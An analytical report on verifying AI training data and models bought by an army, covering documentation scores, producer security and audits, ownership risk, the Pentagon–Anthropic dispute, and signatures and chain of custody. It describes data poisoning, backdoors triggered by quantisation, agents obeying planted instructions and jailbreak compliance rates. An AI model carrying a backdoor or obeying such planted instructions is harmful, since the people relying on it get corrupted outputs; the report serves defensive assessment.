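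The AIBOMs' average completeness score of 54 out of 100 overstates how much information they contain. The scoring tool gives points for each field present, and before penalties practically every file earned 28 points for basics such as the format's name, a serial number and the supplier's name. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, so a force that accepted any AIBOM scoring above 45 would have rejected none of them. Almost all the files had something in the description field, but only 211 of them, or 0.2 per cent, had more than placeholder text there.

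Image models have a named dataset more often than the average model. In Erfan and colleagues' breakdown by task, 914 of 1,082 image-classification models (84 per cent) had one, compared with 38 per cent of models that generate text. The army can therefore often learn which dataset its downloaded model was trained on, though the name alone does not show which copy the makers used or what they removed from it.

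The tool probably caused some of the blanks. Erfan and colleagues found no evaluation metrics in any of their files, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports them in more than 90 per cent of 100 model cards from the same website. The samples differ, but not enough to explain that gap. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared. An assessor who finds an empty AIBOM should read the model card before concluding that the makers recorded nothing.

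Medical imaging is the closest match to the ally's footage, since experts there also annotate large numbers of images. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for such data, gives four well-known datasets an average of 8 per cent for provenance. Three have no record of who made each annotation. The fourth describes its annotation procedure but hides the annotators' identities and has no machine-readable record of the tool or date for each annotation. The scores are harsh, because the standard did not exist when the datasets were produced. Still, an army with records like these could not run the comparison of nine analysts described above.

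Proprietary data may be even worse documented. Most of the voice datasets that Hutiri and colleagues studied had at least some provenance information, but the proprietary ones were an exception. The finding is weak because only about 7 per cent of the datasets were proprietary, but it is worrying for a force that buys from contractors.

Public records of governance are even scarcer. All 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index publish a change log and seven publish rules for numbering and retiring versions, but only three disclose how they organise the teams that build their main model. A public change log is mainly for customers who want to know what is new, and would not normally show who approved a change to the training code. Very few of the voice datasets had documented procedures for removing records, managing versions or withdrawing the dataset.

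Buyers can get companies to disclose more by asking. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores and discussed them, the average score rose by almost ten points. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs. This is probably because business customers demand such information. A defence ministry can demand more than most customers, but it cannot count on an answer. Of the 23 companies the researchers approached, seven agreed to submit a report.

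### Whether a record can be trusted

Anyone who can corrupt a dataset can probably also write its datasheet. Someone who uploads an altered version of a famous model can copy the original model card word for word, and the altered version will look as well documented as the original. Erfan and colleagues' 269 highest-scoring files came largely from well-known model families and their redistributed or compressed versions. Nothing suggests that these copies are malicious, but their high scores come mainly from the original's documentation and provide little information about whoever handled the file afterwards.

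Defenders of documentation can answer that a claim can be checked if it is specific. "We labelled the data carefully" is too vague. Suppose the ally states that four analysts each worked for 80 days and that each of a million frames was labelled by two of them. That comes to 6,250 labels per analyst per day, or one every 4.6 seconds for eight hours without a break. The army can see from these figures alone that something is wrong. It can also compare the stated dates with flight logs, or ask for both sets of labels and calculate how often the analysts agreed.

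Anyone who falsifies detailed records has to keep the details consistent with each other and with facts the army can learn elsewhere. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to look for inconsistencies, in which assessors interview each group involved in a system, from managers to users, and also examine the data, models and test results. If the ally's analysts describe a different labelling procedure from the one in the datasheet, the army has found a problem that it could not have found by reading the datasheet alone. Such checks will often catch careless producers and salesmen who exaggerate, but a careful forger can pass them, especially a hostile intelligence service with time to prepare.

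Specific claims also help guard against false records because they create liability. Powell and Oswald's interviewees strongly emphasised contracts, and the study suggests clauses that require contractors to provide evidence of where datasets came from, disclose test results, and report and repair faults. A contractor that signs such terms has a financial reason not to invent a provenance record.

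Liability works for only one of the army's three sources, the contractor. The makers of the downloaded model have no contract with the army. The ally has made a promise to a friendly government and would lose trust by breaking it, but the army is unlikely to take it to court. Even with the contractor, the company is liable, while the person who tampers with the model may be an employee working for someone else. The army would also receive compensation only after the classifier had failed. Liability therefore protects reasonably well against negligence and exaggeration, but poorly against sabotage.

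An accurate record can also accompany a corrupted item, for example when an honest producer fails to notice an intruder. Kim and colleagues assess both how people built a system and how well it turned out, because either assessment alone is incomplete. They do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. Double labelling and requiring approval for changes plausibly reduce tampering, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. A good production record should raise the army's confidence less than its length and polish might suggest.

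It is just as easy to read too much into gaps in a record. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data, so a company that stays silent may still have clean data. The army should treat the gap as missing evidence and remain highly uncertain. It should count silence as a sign of tampering only when a producer refuses to answer a narrow question without an obvious commercial or legal reason.

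### Grading the evidence

Hutiri and colleagues turned each of 143 indicators into a question about a dataset's documentation, with four possible answers: not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification. A "no" means only that the information is absent. A "yes" means that the documentation covers the point, but someone still has to judge whether the dataset itself meets the standard.

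That scale covers only what the producer supplies. The table below extends it to what others have confirmed, using as an example the ally's claim that it labelled every frame twice.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing | The producer has made no statement | The datasheet has no section on labelling |
| 1. Bare assertion | A general claim that would be hard to prove false | "Experienced analysts checked all labels" |
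| 2. Specific claim | Names, dates or numbers that could prove false | Two of nine listed analysts labelled each frame and agreed on 94 per cent |
| 3. Supported claim | The producer hands over the material behind the claim | Both sets of labels, the written instructions and the work log |
| 4. Independently checked | Someone outside the producer examines that material and confirms the claim | The army recalculates the 94 per cent and interviews the analysts separately |
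| 5. Independently reproduced | Someone outside the producer repeats the work and gets a matching result | The army's own analysts relabel a random sample from the original files |

Each grade applies to a single claim. The ally might reach grade 4 on labelling and grade 0 on where the footage came from, and an average of 2 would hide that nobody knows its origin. The grades measure how well the evidence supports a claim, so a work log proving that one analyst labelled half the footage alone would count as strong evidence even though the practice is weak.

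Most public records would fall between 0 and 2. For example, a dataset's name in an AIBOM is a specific claim, while a placeholder description does not count as an assertion. Grades 4 and 5 depend on the outsider's independence, so a check by a firm the producer chose and paid deserves less weight than one by the army's own staff.

Even grade 5 has limits, because a random sample can easily miss a few hundred false labels in a million. A good match shows that the ally generally labelled the data as it said it did, but does not rule out a small, targeted attack.

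Reproducing a model's training is harder. Among the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model. IBM also described the data in enough detail for them to rebuild it. Retraining can reveal that somebody swapped the weights or interfered with the original training, but it cannot show that the data is clean, because a second model trained on the same poisoned data will probably learn the same backdoor.

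## The producer's security practices, ownership and audits

A good labelling record shows what the ally's analysts did with the footage, but not who else could have changed it while it sat on the ally's servers. To judge that, the army needs to know how the ally controls access, whether it would notice an intruder or a disloyal employee, and who outside the organisation has checked its security.

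### Practices that protect integrity

The most useful single fact about a producer is how many people have write access to the data or the weights, which lets them alter the files rather than only copy them. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that anyone who can write to data storage could make subtle changes to training data. Different teams usually train, fine-tune and deploy a language model, and the model is kept in separate storage between stages. Loose permissions on any of those stores could let an insider change the weights, and every application built on them would inherit the change.

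Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would tamper with a model for an enemy. If 200 people can overwrite the weights, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them would do so. If only ten can, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Requiring a colleague to approve each change, a form of separation of duties, reduces the risk further. If one of five engineers has to make each change and one of five reviewers has to approve it, the attacker needs a disloyal person in both groups. The chance of that is about 1 in 40,000 if disloyalty in one group is unrelated to disloyalty in the other. That assumption is unlikely to hold against an intelligence service, which will try to recruit a reviewer once it has recruited an engineer.

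Logs need similar protection from the people whose changes they record. In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later fingerprints to hide the change, so the producer should also keep a copy on a machine that its administrators cannot access.

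Access controls do little against an employee whose job is to make changes. Producers rely on other measures, such as background checks, removing access on the day someone changes jobs, and alerts for unusual activity. Relabeling 4,000 frames in one night ought to trigger an alert, but mislabeling five a day probably will not.

The producer also has suppliers. It may hire a labelling company and rent servers, and it almost certainly uses open-source software. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a compromised software package that silently modifies training data. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to identify subcontractors as well as suppliers, and to require both direct and third-party suppliers to report incidents when they discover them.

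| Practice | Evidence the army can request | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can change data or weights | The list of accounts with write access, and the date of its last review | An intruder who takes over one of those accounts |
| Separation of duties | A sample of changes, showing who made and who approved each | Two people working together |
| Tamper-evident logs | The log, and a copy from a separate machine | Changes made before logging began |
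| Insider-threat measures | The vetting standard, and past alerts with their outcomes | A vetted employee whom an enemy recruits later |
| Control of subcontractors | Their names, and the terms that bind them | Poison in public data that a subcontractor used |
| Disclosure of breaches | Past incident reports, with dates of discovery and notice | Intrusions that nobody noticed |

A clean incident history is hard to interpret, because a producer that never looks for intruders will also have nothing to report. Several small incidents that the producer found itself and reported promptly may be better evidence of good security than a clean history.

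### Strong on secrecy, weak on integrity

AI companies have a commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing their model weights, so a company may encrypt the weights, ban portable drives and block large transfers out of its network. These measures do not stop an engineer from overwriting a file inside the network. Monitoring for outbound transfers of hundreds of gigabytes also will not detect a few hundred false labels entering the network.

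Secrecy can make tampering harder to find, because fewer people see the training data and outside auditors have trouble getting access. A well-run open-source project protects no secrets, but anyone can see each change and who approved it. The army should therefore ask separately who can read a producer's data and weights and who can change them, and should not treat a producer's clearance to handle classified material as proof that its weights are safe from tampering.

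Official standards also focus more on confidentiality than on integrity. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, the main security standard for American defence contractors' own networks, sets 110 requirements for protecting the confidentiality of sensitive but unclassified information. Some of them also help protect integrity, including those on separating duties and protecting logs from alteration. But the requirements are general rules for computer networks, and none covers poisoned training data.

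### How far to trust a producer's report on itself

In self-attestation, a producer states that it follows certain practices. This is inexpensive, and the producer knows its own systems better than any outside inspector does, but it also has a strong incentive to resolve doubts in its own favor.

For years, most US Department of Defense contractors that held sensitive information assessed themselves against the 110 requirements and sent the department a score. A perfect score is 110. Each unmet requirement deducts one, three or five points, and the lowest possible score is −203.

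In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142. According to the US Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case. In another settlement that year, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over allegations that included reporting a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment. The settlement did not establish liability.

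The department's inspector general concluded in a 2019 audit that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. In 2023, the inspector general reviewed several years of such audits and found the same kinds of weakness repeatedly.

MORSECORP's score was wrong by 246 points on a scale that spans 313, which shows how large the error can be. We can't estimate from these findings what share of contractors overstate their security, because prosecutors pursue the worst cases and auditors did not choose a random sample.

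The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and either the contractor or an accredited outside firm assesses compliance every three years, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check. At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies, which makes a false report easier to prosecute.

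CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. The rule introduces outside certification at Level 2 from 10 November 2026 and at Level 3 a year later, and applies in full from November 2028. The department estimated in 2024 that about 77,000 of some 221,000 companies would need an outside certificate. Most of the rest would continue to assess themselves at Level 1.

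Outside certification has weaknesses too. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, although the rules bar a firm from assessing a client it has advised on preparing for the assessment. In January 2025, the inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessors. A contractor can hold a conditional Level 2 certificate with only 88 points, but it must fix the remaining faults within 180 days.

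For the vehicle classifier, CMMC would at most cover the contractor, not the ally or the makers of the free model. Purchases that consist only of standard commercial products are also exempt.

### What a customer's own audit adds

A customer can ask about the specific item it is buying, unlike a certifier, which applies the same checklist to every producer. The army's auditors could randomly pick 50 changes to the training data, trace each to the person who made it, and ask that person why. They could also check whether every account that can change the model's weights belongs to someone still employed on the project.

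Before signing the contract, the army needs to secure the right to audit the producer. A useful clause would let its auditors read the logs, visit at short notice, interview staff without managers in the room, and do the same at subcontractors. It should also allow a new audit after a change of owner or a major retraining, because auditors see the system only as it was during their visit.

An ally might accept similar visits if the army opened its own labelling centre in return, but most makers of free models have no reason to admit anyone.

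These rights are of little use to a force without specialists to exercise them. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the US military mostly rents its commercial AI and so has limited capacity to oversee the models and the data pipelines behind them. They want the government to rebuild that expertise, even though it would cost more at first. Auditors who cannot follow a training log have to rely on the producer's explanation of it, which makes the audit a form of self-attestation.

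### Do good practices predict good outcomes?

No public study compares AI producers' security practices with later poisoning of their data or models, and too few cases are confirmed to make one possible. The closest evidence, from ordinary software and company networks, is mixed.

In a 2022 study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Nusrat Zahan and colleagues examined whether a project's security score was related to the number of flaws that outsiders reported in it. They scored packages from the main JavaScript and Python libraries with the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that checks open-source projects for practices such as code review. Four practices mattered most in their models: active maintenance, code review, protection of the main copy of the code, and a published security policy. But the models explained only 9 to 12 per cent of the variation in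 the number of reported flaws, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported flaws.

One likely reason is that popular, well-run projects attract more people who look for flaws and make it easier to report them. The same would probably happen with AI. A model that hundreds of researchers have examined will have more known problems than one nobody has tested. An army that chose the model with fewer known problems could end up with the worse one.

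Yang Liu and colleagues obtained stronger results for company networks in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They trained a program to predict security incidents from 258 signs that anyone can observe from outside an organisation, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from its addresses. In tests against more than 1,000 reported incidents, the program identified 90 per cent of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that did not.

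Those rates would produce many false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 producers will have a breach next year. The program would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged producers would have a breach. A clean result would be more informative, since only two of the 884 unflagged producers would have a breach. The army could run such a check on a company that refuses to answer questions.

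These results support treating an AI producer's visible carelessness as a warning. Misconfigured servers are easier to break into, and an intruder may be able to change data as well as steal it. But Liu and colleagues predicted many kinds of reported incidents, and most breaches don't involve tampering with training data. Signs visible from outside would also miss a disloyal engineer or poisoned data from public sources. Good network security should therefore raise the army's confidence a little, mainly because it makes a break-in less likely.

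### Ownership and country of origin

Owners can decide who works on a model and what goes into it, and a government may be able to compel the owners. The Australian Signals Directorate lists ownership among the factors to assess, because an owner's control and influence can affect a system's performance or bias and may change over time. A company may be sold within months of passing an audit.

Most of the recent argument concerns Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after investigating American companies that use these models. They warn of a repeat of the Huawei case, in which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment that carriers had bought because it was cheap and worked. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment,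 because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Much of the chairmen's case is about matters other than integrity. They object to state subsidies, possible dependence on Chinese suppliers, and the models' growing usefulness for cyberattacks. For example, they report that NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. That is a good reason to worry about what attackers will do with the model, but it does not suggest that anyone has tampered with it.

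The chairmen also contend in the report that these models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for training. A developer that did this would have a strong reason to hide where its data came from, so its provenance records would deserve less trust.

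The case for using the models starts with the freedom to customise them and with their price and performance, which the chairmen themselves acknowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Unlike users of many closed models, those who run a model on their own machines do not have to send data to the developer, can test the model for as long as they like, and hold a copy that the developer cannot change.

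A backdoor already in a model's weights remains when an army runs the model locally, so the army has to consider who could have planted one and why. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives the Chinese government a legal means of demanding changes to a model. The government would have an obvious motive if the army were a likely opponent. Neither the law nor the motive shows that it has made such a demand. A backdoor in a free model would also reach every other user, and the developer would lose foreign customers if researchers found it.

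In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

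These are serious faults in a system that reads enemy documents, but they show that the models had weak defences, not that somebody had altered them. The results are also more than a year old and apply to three named models. They are of little use in judging other Chinese developers, and even less in judging an image classifier.

A private test found behaviour closer to that of a backdoor. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of ordinary tests, but in 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. An army that tested the model only on ordinary coding tasks would have missed this increase. CrowdStrike suggested that it could be an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that Chinese systems can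 spread security vulnerabilities even when no one in Beijing acts to make this happen.

Country of origin is therefore useful evidence about opportunity and motive, but poor evidence that any particular file is corrupted. The army should start with less confidence in a model from a hostile state, and test it harder or keep it away from targeting. A friendly country of origin gives limited reassurance, because an enemy can recruit an engineer in an allied country, and an American product may be a renamed Chinese model. The army has to ask where the parent model came from as well as the nationality of the company selling the product.

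### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally designated the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic makes the language model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024.

The dispute began over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

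The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the department's case, which was based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that a model under a hostile company's control might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He cited Anthropic's restrictions, its statements to the press, and one executive's questioning of how a contractor had used Claude. Government lawyers later narrowed the technical fear to "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic would supply a corrupted new version.

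Anthropic answered that it had no access to Claude once the model was on the department's systems, and that the department and its cloud providers tested every new version before use. The department had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she found that an open argument over terms was no basis for inferring that the company would turn to sabotage. She held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that it fell outside the procurement law in question, which concerns covert acts by an adversary.

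The department had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. On 25 September, that court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not accuse the company of bad faith. It held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

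Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling turns a law meant to protect against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request. The department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by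 October*, reports that Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models.

The label gives another buyer little information about integrity. A restriction stated openly in a contract may make a model unsuitable for a mission, but it is not a secret or wrongful alteration. The department produced no altered file or suspicious test result, and its fear about future versions would apply to any supplier that trains new models. If the majority's reading is upheld, a supplier can receive the label for doing what its contract allows.

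The limits of the designation support the same conclusion. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers said the label under the first law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Someone who feared a poisoned model would normally worry about that use, since the model could insert flaws into the code. The lawyers added that the department could forbid that use by other means.

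Judge Lin noted that the department's record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. That is a fair legal criticism, but the department's technical concern still needs an answer, because passing such tests does not prove that a model has no backdoor. A buyer should also grade each new version separately, because the evidence about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

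The case also shows why the assessor needs to be independent. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael provided it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. A buyer should read the reasons and evidence behind such a label and check who wrote them. The lack of a label is no more informative about integrity. In May, eight companies agreed to supply AI for lawful operational use on the department's classified networks, but a buyer can't tell from that agreement how many of their staff can change the models' weights.

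### A bill to make suppliers report

A bill in the US Senate would ask suppliers for that sort of information. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It was still a proposal on 8 October, when Vincent (2026) described it in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to model weights and training, and any known sabotage or unauthorised access to their data or models. They would also have to report worrying behaviour by the models, such as evading safeguards.

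Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability or troubling behaviour within seven days of judging it material.

These requirements cover integrity better than CMMC does, because they deal directly with weights and training and name sabotage as well as theft. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, and MORSECORP's score shows how inaccurate such reports can be. Regular certification would help mainly by making a false statement riskier for the official who signs it. The department would still need its own auditors to check a company's list of people with access.

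The threshold would also leave out many suppliers. The bill is aimed at deals like the contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with four leading AI companies in 2025. A small contractor that fine-tunes a vehicle classifier for $2 million would not have to report anything, and neither would the makers of the free model it started from.

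## Hashes, signatures and the chain of custody

Even if a producer has excellent security, someone may alter its files in transit or in storage. Cryptography lets the army detect such changes without trusting whoever carried or stored the files.

### From a hash to a signed list of files

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit number whether the file holds one photograph or 50 gigabytes of model weights. Anyone who runs the program on an identical file gets the same number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

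Suppose the ally calculates the hash of a video clip and sends the hash to the army by a separate route. The army then calculates the hash of the clip it received. If the two match, the army has the same clip that the ally hashed. If they differ, something has changed, but the army can't tell from the hashes whether a transmission error corrupted the clip or someone doctored a tank in the footage.

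Hashes would also reveal when an attacker has replaced pictures in a web dataset. In guidance from May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British and New Zealand partners advise curators to attach a hash to every picture, and users to discard any download that does not match. Users who follow this advice would also lose harmless pictures that a website had only resized.

A hash gives little protection if it sits on the same web page as the file, because an attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The producer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A program combines the file's hash with the private key to make the signature, and the receiver uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. An attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for an altered file. The army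 must still be sure that the public key belongs to the producer, so it should get the key from a trusted official or a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a key.

A model usually consists of several files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) recommends that the producer list the hashes of all the files in a manifest and sign the manifest. The receiver decides whether it trusts the signer, checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each result with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the model fails. The receiver should repeat the check just before loading the model, in case someone altered it in storage, and should reject any file not listed in the manifest.

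*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these manifests, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any type of model. Producers can sign with their own keys or use a service called Sigstore. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties a signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a log. If the log is public, a producer can search it for signatures that someone else has made in its name. An army that does not want to reveal what it signs can run a private version of Sigstore.

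NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue this way since March 2025. Signing datasets is less established, and Google (2025) still described it as a future goal that April. However, the OMS format can already include datasets, so the ally could use it to sign a folder of clips.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since someone with the private key signed them, but not that the files were sound when they were signed. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the eight-country guidance, warns that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication. If a disloyal analyst labels 200 tanks as trucks on Monday and the ally signs the footage on Tuesday, the army's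 signature check will succeed even though the labels are wrong.

The same thing has happened with ordinary software. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into updates to SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was building them. SolarWinds had then signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers had installed them.

Signing a model earlier leaves less time for undetected tampering. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. NVIDIA added signing to its publishing process, so a valid NVIDIA signature does not by itself rule out a change made inside the company before the model was signed.

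A signature also shows only who signed the item. The attackers who put malicious models on Hugging Face could have signed them under their own names, and the signatures would have been valid. The army therefore needs a list of the signers it accepts for each item. It would then reject a copy of a well-known model that a stranger had altered and uploaded under a similar name.

### Following the footage through several holders

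The ally's footage changes several times before the contractor uses it, and each legitimate change gives it a new hash. CoSAI wants a new signature after every transformation, and the Australian Signals Directorate, in its 2025 guidance, asks whoever changes a dataset to sign the new version. The signed entries together form a chain of custody. In this invented example, letters stand for hashes.

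| Entry | Signer | Action | Hash received | Hash passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone unit | Exported the sensor files | – | A |
| 2 | Labelling centre | Added the labels | A | B |
| 3 | Ally's release office | Removed locations and compressed the video | B | C |
| 4 | Contractor | Removed duplicate frames | C | D |
| 5 | Contractor | Fine-tuned the downloaded model, hash M, on the footage | D and M | E |

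The army starts with the delivered model, confirms that its hash is E, and works backwards. It checks every signature and that each holder received exactly what the previous one passed on. If every check passes, nobody altered the footage between one signer and the next. The army still doesn't know whether the signers did only what they stated. The contractor could have relabelled some tanks while removing duplicates, and the army would need both versions of the footage, not only their hashes, to find out.

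Suppose the release office kept no record, so entry 3 is missing. Nothing then connects version B to version C. The first two signatures remain valid, but they apply to files that the army does not have. Even excellent evidence that two analysts labelled every frame of version B is no longer firm evidence about version C. The contractor's entries still show what happened after C, but the contractor cannot fill the gap by signing C, because it did not see what the release office did.

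The army may be able to recover part of the lost evidence. Compression should not have changed the labels, so the army can compare the labels in B and C exactly. Compression did legitimately change the pictures, so the army can compare those only approximately, and an attacker could have hidden clean-label poison in the differences. If the release office still has B and the compression settings, it can compress B again and check whether the result matches C.

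A signed chain also needs protection against someone removing entries. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends an append-only database, where users can add records but not change old ones. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. For models, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training, and verifying it before the next stage. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA, a specification for describing how software was built, to add this kind of history to model signatures.

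### Repeating a step to check it

Programmers already check some software by rebuilding it. In a reproducible build, an independent person compiles the published source code and gets exactly the same file as the producer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a widely used free operating system, pass such tests. The paper investigates whether the same check works for quantised models, whose weights are stored less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A contractor might quantise the vehicle classifier to run it on a drone.

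Third parties often produce the quantised version of a model, so the original developer's signature does not cover the smaller file. If the third party signs it, the signature will be valid whether the file is clean or has a backdoor. To check the file, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare hashes.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion, although the original weights and calibration data seemed to be available for up to 148. All of them lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only what the model cards disclosed, and seven on an ordinary PC processor after supplying two missing details.

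One of those details was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds between a multiplication and an addition. Keeping this setting the same made no measurable difference to the quality of the model tested, so producers could close much of this gap with little effort. Without a fixed setting, conversions done in good faith can differ, and a verifier may mistake tampering for harmless variation. Liu and Tsai estimate that random changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could go unnoticed in their tests, and their statistical check did not detect a targeted change.

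An exact match rules out tampering during the conversion, but not a problem in the original weights. An attacker can design weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. An untampered conversion would then activate the backdoor, and every verifier who repeated it would get a matching hash.

Retraining a model is much harder to reproduce than converting one. Training starts from random or existing weights, usually shuffles the data, and makes thousands or millions of small adjustments to the weights. Processors round their results, so the order in which they add and subtract numbers can change the result. For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, a processor that keeps about seven significant digits gets 0 if it does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each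 time, and the tiny differences this causes affect every later adjustment.

To get identical weights, the army would need the same data in the same order, the same random numbers and software, and usually the same kind of processor. It would also need settings that fix the order in which numbers are added, which can slow training. This could be practical for the contractor's short fine-tuning run if the contract required it from the start. Few buyers could afford to repeat the training of a large language model. If the weights differ, hashes cannot show whether the cause was rounding or tampering.

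### Proving which data a model was trained on

Researchers are looking for ways to check training without repeating all of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records every update to the weights during training. For each update, it saves a hash of the data used and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, then links the records in a signed chain. It also repeats a random sample of updates. If the trainer secretly added data to one of the sampled updates, the repeated update will not produce weights that match the recorded fingerprint.

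For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Repeating 1 per cent of updates was enough to almost always detect undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

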